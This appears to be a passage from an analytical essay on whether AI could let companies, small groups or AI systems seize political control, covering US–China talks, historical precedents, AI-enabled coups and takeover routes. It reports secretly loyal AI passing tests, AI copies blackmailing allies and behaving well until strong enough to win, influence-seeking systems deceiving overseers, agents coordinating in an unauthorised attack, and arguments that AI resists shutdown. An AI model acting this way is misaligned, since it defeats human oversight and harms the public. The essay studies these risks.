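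Earlier attempts at restraint had similar problems. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. It wanted inspections in place before it did so, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and they never agreed. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences, which kept each vulnerable to the other's missiles. It lasted thirty years and ended six months after the United States announced it was leaving. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to stay vulnerable, but also that a much stronger state can withdraw quickly.

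Restraint may be in the leader's own interest. People who want to race often treat the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a table in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman reply that the dangers of a race threaten the winner too, so mutual restraint is better than winning. They call this a trust dilemma.

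For example, suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Holding back is then the best response to a rival that holds back. But a state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, so it should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other side will too. That confidence is hard to reach when neither side can see inside the other's laboratories, and a leader that thinks the dangers are exaggerated would not hold back at all.

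### The US–China talks

The United States and China have begun to discuss these dangers. Their officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, which Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. At a summit later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. According to InfoCom, the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would count, or what information each side would share.

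In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the AI dialogue with China had been launched and that the two countries were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them.

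These talks mostly concern accidents, which neither government wants. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* gives examples from outside experts, such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A warning channel could prevent a war, because the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for sabotage. To use it, both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

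The announced terms include no limit on computing power, no division of the gains and no promise to leave the other side's nuclear forces alone, so they do little about the commitment problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. As long as China believes this, it has less reason to attack, but also less reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

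The talks could still lead to an agreement on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons in 1972. If AI shifts the balance of power within months, the countries now in talks won't have nine years to get from a warning channel to such an agreement.

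## Could a company or a small group turn the lead into political control?

Private companies build the AI systems that the governments in these talks are discussing, so the actor with the largest lead may be a company. That company would first have to deal with its own government.

A very rich company can still depend on its government for almost everything it owns. Its shares, patents and contracts have value because courts and police enforce them. Its data centres need land, building permits, imported chips and a connection to the power grid. A government can freeze its bank accounts, arrest its managers or occupy its buildings. In the earlier identity for military force, a company's *Y* may be large, but its *s* is close to zero because most countries forbid private armies.

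### The East India Company

The strongest precedent for a company becoming a ruler is the East India Company in Bengal, the richest province of the declining Mughal empire. By the 1750s the company had a royal monopoly on British trade with Asia, good credit in London and India, and its own troops, most of them Indian. It traded in Bengal with the permission of the local ruler, the nawab.

In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, seized the company's base at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured it for the company. The company then conspired to replace the nawab with the help of some of his commanders and the Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers. At Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against roughly 50,000, but the conspirators commanded much of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. One of them, Mir Jafar, became nawab and promised the company and its officers enormous payments.

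These debts gave the company power over the government. When Mir Jafar fell behind, the company replaced him in 1760 with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who handed over the taxes of three districts. Mir Qasim later went to war over abuses by the company's traders, and the company defeated him and his allies, including the Mughal emperor, at Buxar in October 1764. In August 1765 the emperor granted the company the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected them to bring in about £3.4 million a year, close to a third of the British government's income. The company used the money to buy Indian goods for sale in London and to pay for a larger army, which could conquer more land to tax. Indian officials kept collecting the taxes, so the company needed few administrators of its own.

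The company had better-drilled soldiers than its opponents and paid them more regularly, but it also exploited a divided court, much as Cortés exploited divisions in Mexico. The British state protected it too. A Royal Navy squadron helped retake Calcutta, and a British army regiment fought at Plassey.

Parliament took control back in stages. In 1767 it made the company pay the government £400,000 a year. When the company ran short of money in the credit crisis of 1772 and asked for help, Parliament lent it £1.4 million but also passed a law that named a governor-general and let ministers see its correspondence about Indian affairs. In 1783 the company's supporters helped defeat a stricter bill and bring down the ministry behind it, but in 1784 the next ministry put a government board in charge of the company's political decisions. The company lost its remaining trade monopolies by 1833, and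 the Crown took over its territory in 1858, after a large rebellion.

The East India Company ruled tens of millions of people in Asia without coming close to ruling Britain, where its directors, shareholders and lenders lived. With its government's approval, an AI company might likewise find a small, divided foreign country easier to dominate than its own. But Parliament took sixteen years after Plassey to impose much control, and it did so when the company needed money. A profitable AI company that grew much faster would give its government less time to act and less leverage over it.

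### Owners who lost to their governments

Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, and his company, Yukos, pumped about a fifth of the country's oil. He also funded opposition parties. In October 2003 armed agents arrested him on his plane, and he spent ten years in prison. The government demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes from Yukos and auctioned its main production business to an unknown company that the state oil company bought within days. In 2014, long after Yukos had ceased to exist, an international tribunal awarded its majority shareholders $50 billion.

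Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Ten days later the authorities stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from raising about $37 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Regulators then fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

Even a company with its own army can lose a confrontation with the state. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the owner of the mercenary company Wagner, seized a Russian military headquarters and sent a column towards Moscow. Few regular soldiers tried to stop the column, but hardly any joined it, and he called off the march within a day. He died in a plane crash two months later.

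These cases overstate how weak owners are, because a public defeat is easier to record than quiet influence. Khodorkovsky had acquired Yukos cheaply in 1995, when the Russian state was short of cash and tycoons were lending it money. In both Russia and Britain, the side that needed money made the concessions. All three men also lived in countries where courts offered little protection against the ruler. Independent courts would make an owner safer from arbitrary seizure, but they might also make it harder for the government to stop a company in time.

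### Could one company outgrow the world?

In an appendix to his essay for Forethought, Davidson calls it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible" that one company could outgrow the rest of the world, as he thinks a country might.

The company would need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its research before its rivals did, and keep it by buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favorable rules or sabotaging competitors. But AI can't produce goods without physical capital such as factories and machines, so the company would also need more than half of the world's productive physical capital. Davidson puts the world total at about $400 trillion, so $1 trillion would buy only 0.25% of it.

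The company would therefore have to use its factories and robots to build more factories and robots before a rival caught up in AI. Going from $1 trillion to $400 trillion takes 8.6 doublings. If the company's monopoly lasted nine months after the purchase, its capital would have to double about once a month, even if nobody else's capital grew. At Davidson's own estimate of roughly one doubling a year just after AGI, that growth would take more than eight years.

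Davidson later decided that this starting point was too pessimistic for the company. By the time the company began building, its software might already have improved far beyond AGI, which would make faster doublings more plausible. A company also has an advantage over a country because its managers can refuse any sale that would spread its technology, whereas a government has to restrain many competing firms.

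But the government would have strong reason to intervene, since the company's factories could also make weapons. Davidson suggests the company might resist by lobbying, fighting antitrust cases and making the government too dependent on its services to act against it. So the company would need considerable political power before it had the economic power that was supposed to give it political power.

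Kokotajlo thinks small entities can capture large ones from within. If he is right, a company could gain political control by capturing a state that already had an army, a police force and the right to tax, without needing half the world's factories.

### Coups with fewer people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-enabled coups* how a small group could take political control. They think that heads of state, military officials and the people who run leading AI projects are the most likely to lead an AI-enabled coup, and that one could succeed even in an established democracy.

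Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and that these people can refuse. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the troops moved slowly and avoided using force, and lawmakers voted within three hours to end martial law. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle if it obeyed whoever gave the orders.

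The table lists the three conditions that worry them, each with safeguards. The pairing is approximate because several safeguards would help in more than one row.

| Condition | What it requires | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| AI openly loyal to a leader | Armed forces or ministries replace many people with AI that follows one person's orders, even illegal ones | Principles for how governments use AI, and enforced rules against misuse |
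| AI with a secret loyalty | Someone hides the loyalty during training, it passes every test, and important institutions then adopt the system | Audits for secret loyalties, and several independent suppliers for critical systems |
| Exclusive access | A few people control AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons | Government oversight of AI projects, and sharing the best systems with several parties |

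A president could most easily use AI systems that are openly loyal, because a president can tell the armed forces which systems to buy and whom those systems should obey. A company's managers don't command an army, so they would have to rely more on secret loyalties or exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues distinguish two ways exclusive access can arise. One project may pull ahead of all the others, or a few people may gain control of a leading project. Competition between companies helps prevent the first, but it doesn't stop a chief executive from using the company's best model without anyone checking.

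Whether a company or small group could seize political control depends heavily on how far the armed forces have automated. If human soldiers do most of the fighting, an AI secretly loyal to the group could give bad advice, leak plans or disable equipment, but the group would still need people to occupy the parliament building. If most weapons are autonomous, controlling their software may be enough. A country could therefore reduce the risk by automating its weapons slowly, though it would be under pressure to keep up with its rivals.

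Using several AI suppliers to guard against a coup can also increase the risk of one. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance, independently of the others, of delivering a system that is secretly loyal to someone other than the government. A government with one supplier faces a 10% risk. With three suppliers, the chance that at least one system is disloyal rises to 27%, while the chance that at least two are is only about 3%. Having several suppliers therefore helps if a coup needs most of the systems but makes the risk worse if one is enough, so the government would also have to make sure that no single system could carry out a coup alone.

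Sharing the best systems with more people would make exclusive access less likely, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the systems from. A person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with a great deal, and a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a person would probably also make it very easy for the AI to take power itself.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

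In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, a leading AI company, fought over who could decide how AI was used. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. From autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

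The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

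The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with worries about the ban. A government can therefore cause a company to lose far more revenue than the government itself provides, because other firms also want to keep the government's business.

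Anthropic sued, and the courts disagreed with each other. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The judge noted that officials had kept negotiating after the ban and that the government was discussing sensitive uses of Mythos, a new Anthropic model. This made it hard to believe that they saw the company as a saboteur. She also said that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

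The ban also rested on another law, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as "manipulating" it under that law, whatever the company's motives. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, the dissenting judge called the government's decision "a spectacular overreach". The ruling covers work for the Defense Department, not the whole federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

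In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

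So far the government has had more power than Anthropic, but within limits. It could hurt Anthropic within hours, while the company needed six months to win a judgment that only partly protected it. But Anthropic kept its restrictions and, unlike Khodorkovsky and Ma, its independence. The government has also not gone as far as forcing it to supply Claude.

Competition helps explain why Anthropic had so little leverage. Hegseth said at the February meeting that his department had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department around the same time. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other companies' AI. A company whose AI was years ahead would be much harder to replace, but the government would also have a much stronger reason to take it over.

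In an argument similar to the worry about secret loyalties, the department's lawyers claimed that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude in advance to reflect the company's own moral views. The California judge found no good reason to believe this. Once a model was delivered, Anthropic could not change it, switch it off or see how the military used it, and the department tested each model before using it. Those facts rule out remote control, but a loyalty hidden during training might survive the tests, so the general worry is reasonable even though the judge found it baseless in this case.

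The dispute also shows that the proposed safeguards can work against each other. A company that refuses to let its AI be used for mass surveillance could obstruct a president trying to seize power, though the same refusal lets unelected managers limit what an elected government does. Multiple suppliers make it harder for any one company to coerce a government, but they also let a government replace a company that refuses.

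### How firmly the government controls the developers

The American government has used its power against one company without imposing strict rules on the industry. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a system for checking the most advanced models for national security risks before release. The checks are voluntary for developers and can take up to a month, according to Newsday. An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

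On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of safeguards: internal controls on each company's models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

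An outside auditor might find a secret loyalty if asked to look for one. None of the four layers limits who inside a company may use its best systems, so the accord does little about exclusive access. It's hard to tell whether the rules are this light because the companies have influence over the government or because the government wants fast development anyway. Trump has described the race with China as having a winner and a loser, and that belief alone could explain the light rules.

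The leading AI companies' revenue is still small compared with the federal government's. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. Together that is about 2.6% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in 2025, and the companies spend much of it on computing. Their combined revenue would have to grow about twelvefold to be as large, relative to federal revenue, as the income Clive expected from Bengal was relative to the British state's. If it tripled every year, that would take a little over two years. But neither company has an army, which the East India Company paid for with its taxes.

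## Could AI systems themselves turn economic importance into control?

Today's AI systems can't own property or hire lawyers, as even a company that depends on its government can. A reader of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggested that an AI controlling resources worth more than half of world output could probably take over by direct military force, even without unusual powers of persuasion. That seems plausible if "controlling" means deciding how those resources are used, but AI systems could do most of the world's work without making those decisions.

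### Work, ownership and command

Suppose AI systems and robots do 95% of the work in an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, and people own all the machines, land and companies. People then receive the whole $100 trillion. They have to spend some of it on electricity and repairs, but the AI systems have no income and no control over how people spend the rest.

Owning a company doesn't guarantee control of it either. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means found in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that managers, rather than shareholders, controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. Shareholders in these companies were too numerous, and their individual stakes too small, for them to direct the managers.

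Other groups have been vital to an economy or an army without owning it, with very different results.

| Group | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people in the American South, 1860 | About 4 million people, who grew most of the cotton that made up over half of US exports | No successful revolt; freedom came through the Civil War |
| Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, 1791 | About 500,000 people, nearly 90% of the population of France's richest colony | Revolt, then independence as Haiti in 1804 |
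| Mamluks in Egypt, 1250 | Slave soldiers at the core of the sultan's army | Killed the new sultan and ruled until 1517 |
| Mayors of the palace in the Frankish kingdom | Officials who ran the king's government and army | One of them, Pepin, deposed the king in 751 |

Enslaved people did essential work in both the American South and Saint-Domingue. In the South, white people outnumbered enslaved people two to one, held the weapons and mostly agreed on keeping slavery. In Saint-Domingue, enslaved people outnumbered everyone else about eight to one, the French Revolution had divided the free population, and Spain armed some of the rebels. The Mamluks had little economic importance, but they had weapons and lived and trained together. Pepin's family had commanded the army for about sixty years, while the kings kept little besides their title.

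Four cases can't establish a rule, but in these, how much of the work a group did mattered less than whether it had weapons, could act together and faced divided masters. AI systems also differ from all these groups because their operators can copy, retrain or delete them. But a trained AI system can also pass on what it knows to a million copies, which no human rebel could do.

### Winning a conflict

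Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, that advanced AI systems could defeat all of humanity if for some reason they tried to. He wanted an argument that would work even if AI were no more intelligent than people, so he relied on numbers. Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computers that trained it could then provide

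$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds}$$

of AI work, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. It is also about 6% of the world's working-age population.

Both inputs could be wrong by a large factor, but the number of copies probably wouldn't stay at 6% for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people.

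The copies would have no bodies at first. Karnofsky thinks they could earn money, recruit or blackmail human allies, and get those allies to rent property for servers beyond their operators' reach. From there they could design weapons or take over robots people had already built. They would mostly behave well until they were strong enough to win, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that would fail.

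Besides economic growth, this route requires that AI systems have aims that conflict with people's, that they cooperate with one another, that they get hold of enough force, and that they survive attempts to switch them off. Karnofsky assumes the conflicting aims and the cooperation for the sake of argument. When a reader asked why AI systems with different goals would cooperate, he replied that there was no clear answer, but he thought they might if developers had trained them in very similar ways, since they could then have more in common with each other than with people. If they didn't cooperate, people could use some of them to guard against the rest, provided those systems were really on people's side.

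There is now some evidence that AI agents can cooperate in ways nobody authorised. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated during a cybersecurity test and joined an attack on another company's systems. We can infer very little from this about whether AI systems could control a state, because the agents came from one developer, were working on the same test, and ran on computers that OpenAI could shut down.

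### Handing over control

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects people to give AI more and more responsibility, and doubts that catastrophe would begin with one powerful AI system taking its creators by surprise. He describes two ways that giving AI this responsibility could go wrong.

In the first, AI gets very good at reaching easily measured goals, which increasingly differ from what people want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the AI might find that suppressing complaints works better than preventing crimes. Investors would still own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use their money to change the world, AI advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. A state that saw the problem and slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

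In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. These systems would do well in training, because behaving well earns a system more responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how common they would be. They could be common, because many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence. But developers improve their systems step by step, so developers might get one that does roughly what they want before any system is sophisticated enough to fool them.

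Influence-seeking AI systems might behave well only as long as people could punish them for misbehaving. A war or a major cyberattack could remove that threat for many systems at about the same time, and they could start acting for themselves without having agreed on a plan. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". People could also lose control without a visible catastrophe. A general might find that automated forces had ignored an order, and that every way of responding depended on the same kind of system. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that he considered a version of this second story the most plausible route to disaster. He compared it to a coup in which AI systems form a new coalition to replace the old order.

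Correlated failures already happen without hidden aims. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and forced airlines to cancel thousands of flights. Technicians repaired most of the machines within days, often by hand. They still knew how to do the work, and the computers didn't resist. Christiano's scenario requires that people have lost that knowledge or that the systems resist.

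People might hand control to AI systems because they could no longer keep up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a century of progress in a decade to being awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials in that position would have good reason to let AI make more of their decisions, even if they knew it would be hard to regain that authority.

### When institutions no longer need people

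In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did all this work, people might keep the vote but lose much of what made governments respect it. In their account, this would require neither a revolt nor AI systems with hidden aims.

The US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, which come mostly from people's work. If AI replaced most workers, the government would have to tax the owners of AI instead, and it would have more reason to listen to a few large companies than to millions of people who paid no tax.

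Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from oil or other resources. The evidence on these states is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969 and still is, so institutions that are strong beforehand may survive. But even the richest oil states need people to serve as police and officials, so they are only a mild version of a state that needs no people.

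Pensioners are another reason for doubt. Most of them neither work nor fight, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old and would object if the government ignored an election. We don't know whether voting rights would last if the government didn't need the work of anyone who would defend those rights.

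People could lose influence without becoming poor. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people get richer while their share of economic power shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford basic goods in a very rich economy, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy. The first could lead to the second, because people who had lost political influence would find it hard to protect their incomes.

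Competition could push institutions in this direction even if nobody wanted the result. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, considers teams that rely on AI so heavily that their output no longer reflects the values of the people in them. If those teams are more efficient than people working alone, the teams will win business from those people, and more of the economy will drift away from what people value. The study doesn't treat all deference to AI as harmful, since following good advice can help someone get what they want.

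Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include many processes that make the problem worse and none that counter it, as if nobody would organise to stop a society sliding towards catastrophe. He points out that people act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. The expectation of advanced AI could therefore cause serious political conflict before the technology arrives.

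This is a good objection to treating the decline as automatic. But opponents need leverage, and strikes would do little once AI did the work. Resistance would therefore be much more effective early on, when people might not yet agree that there was anything to resist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of getting it back. People could meet this definition while still holding every official position.

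The three routes need different things besides economic growth.

| Premise | AI systems win a conflict | People hand over control | Institutions stop needing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with conflicting aims | Needed | Poorly chosen targets may be enough | Not needed |
| Cooperation between different developers' systems | Needed, unless one developer's systems are strong enough | No agreement needed if many fail together | Not needed |
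| Access to force | AI must seize or build it | People provide it | AI replaces soldiers and police who could refuse orders |
| People can't switch off or replace the AI | Needed | Needed | Needed, though the obstacle may be cost or politics |

The third route depends least on what AI systems do and most on politics, since legislators, courts and voters would all have to fail to respond, possibly for many years. It also overlaps with the danger that people will use obedient AI to seize power, because a small group can more easily take over a government that no longer needs its citizens.

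### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in charge.

Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about speed. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Progress in the first doesn't guarantee progress in the others, and Narayanan emphasises the big gap between AI models and products. A review in the legal journal Jotwell explains that adoption requires slow and messy changes across society, which nobody can speed up by buying more chips. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

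Unreliable AI also slows adoption. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, co-authored by Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. Small error rates compound over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only about 37% of the time.

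Their other argument is that a system can be very capable and still have little power, because its power depends on what people let it do. Companies can limit its permissions, monitor its actions, require human approval for anything irreversible, and keep a way to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of control. They also think that companies will want this control for commercial reasons, and that a system will have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with important ones.

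One critic, oliviahelens, agrees in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains. It says it isn't clear what people would move to if AI took over most decisions, including those of a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook.

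Trying AI out in minor roles first should catch incompetent systems, but not necessarily the ones Christiano worries about, which would behave well to get larger roles. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on through testing and monitoring. They may be right, but the testing has to improve as fast as the systems do. Human approval could also become a formality. An officer who has to approve 1,000 targets a day, and knows that the enemy doesn't wait for approval, will probably stop checking most of them.

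Much of the disagreement is about whether the transformation will happen in the form others imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor find the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent, and they don't expect AI and robots to replace people across the economy within a few years. If they are right about the speed, people will have decades to notice and correct failures. Otherwise, their methods of control might still work, but people would have to introduce them much faster and apply them to far more capable systems.

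### Trade instead of conflict

Other writers accept that AI systems may become powerful and have their own aims, but doubt that conflict would be the best way for these systems to pursue those aims. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that current law makes conflict more likely because it lets people switch off or retrain any AI system whose aims they dislike. Such a system has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that both sides would gain more from continuing to trade than from fighting.

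Trade can help both sides even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or one repair. The AI system gives up ten designs for each repair it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI system gives the person five designs for a repair, both are better off. Economists call this comparative advantage. But it doesn't guarantee that the person earns enough to live on, and the gain to the AI system becomes trivial if it can cheaply make a robot to do the repairs.

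Matthew Barnett makes a similar case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He thinks AI systems with legal ways of pursuing their aims would have less reason to use violence, because war destroys resources and they might lose. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), Robin Hanson suggested that AI systems that rely on law to keep peace among themselves would also have a reason not to take people's property, since doing so could undermine the rules that protect their own property.

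A simple condition shows how much this reassurance depends on the balance of power. Let *s* be the share of all resources that AI systems would have if they kept the peace. If they fight, let *p* be their chance of winning everything that survives, and *c* the share of resources that the war destroys. If losing leaves them with nothing, and they care only about resources, they do better by fighting when

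$$p(1-c) > s.$$

If AI systems have an even chance of winning a war that destroys half of everything, fighting would leave them with 25% of the original resources on average, so they would rather keep the peace if they already have 30%. If they later become 95% sure of winning and the war would destroy only 10%, fighting would leave them with about 86% on average, and they would prefer peace only if they already had at least that much. Hanson's point makes fighting less attractive, and the AI systems might also care about keeping their promises. But as they got stronger, trade alone would protect people less and less.

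The Cherokee had this problem with the United States. In the eighteenth century they were valuable trading partners and allies of the British colonies. By the 1820s they had a written constitution, a legal system and treaties with the American government, but their neighbours wanted their land more than their trade. The Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1832, but the army forced most of them to leave in 1838.

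Property rights would also let AI systems turn their work into ownership, which they can't do today. Suppose AI systems owned 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 30% a year while people's grew by 5%. After about 22 years, they would own half of everything without having broken any law. People would be almost three times as rich as before and might be content. But they would depend on the AI systems to respect their property, much as the weaker side in a treaty depends on the stronger side to keep it. The proposals for peaceful trade therefore protect people better against war than against a loss of control.

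### What economic transformation would change

If AI systems defeated humanity today, they would soon stop working, because they depend on power stations, mines and chip factories that people run. Robots that could build and maintain all of these would remove that obstacle, but they would not give AI systems command of an army, allies among other developers' systems, or a reason to fight people.

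Economic transformation alone therefore doesn't imply that people would lose control, but it would make control harder to recover once lost. A country where AI did 95% of the work could still switch it off, but would then lose most of its food, medicine and transport until people relearned how to provide them. Its government would hesitate to do that on suspicion, or even on fairly good evidence.

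A country could keep this option open by leaving people in command of its weapons, buying AI from several developers, and holding regular drills in which its power grid and hospitals run without AI. Cold Takes warns that making sure one's own country builds advanced AI first is not enough, because moving too quickly could be catastrophic for everyone. But a government that believed it was in a race would be tempted to cut these precautions first, since they would slow it down every day and might never visibly prevent anything.
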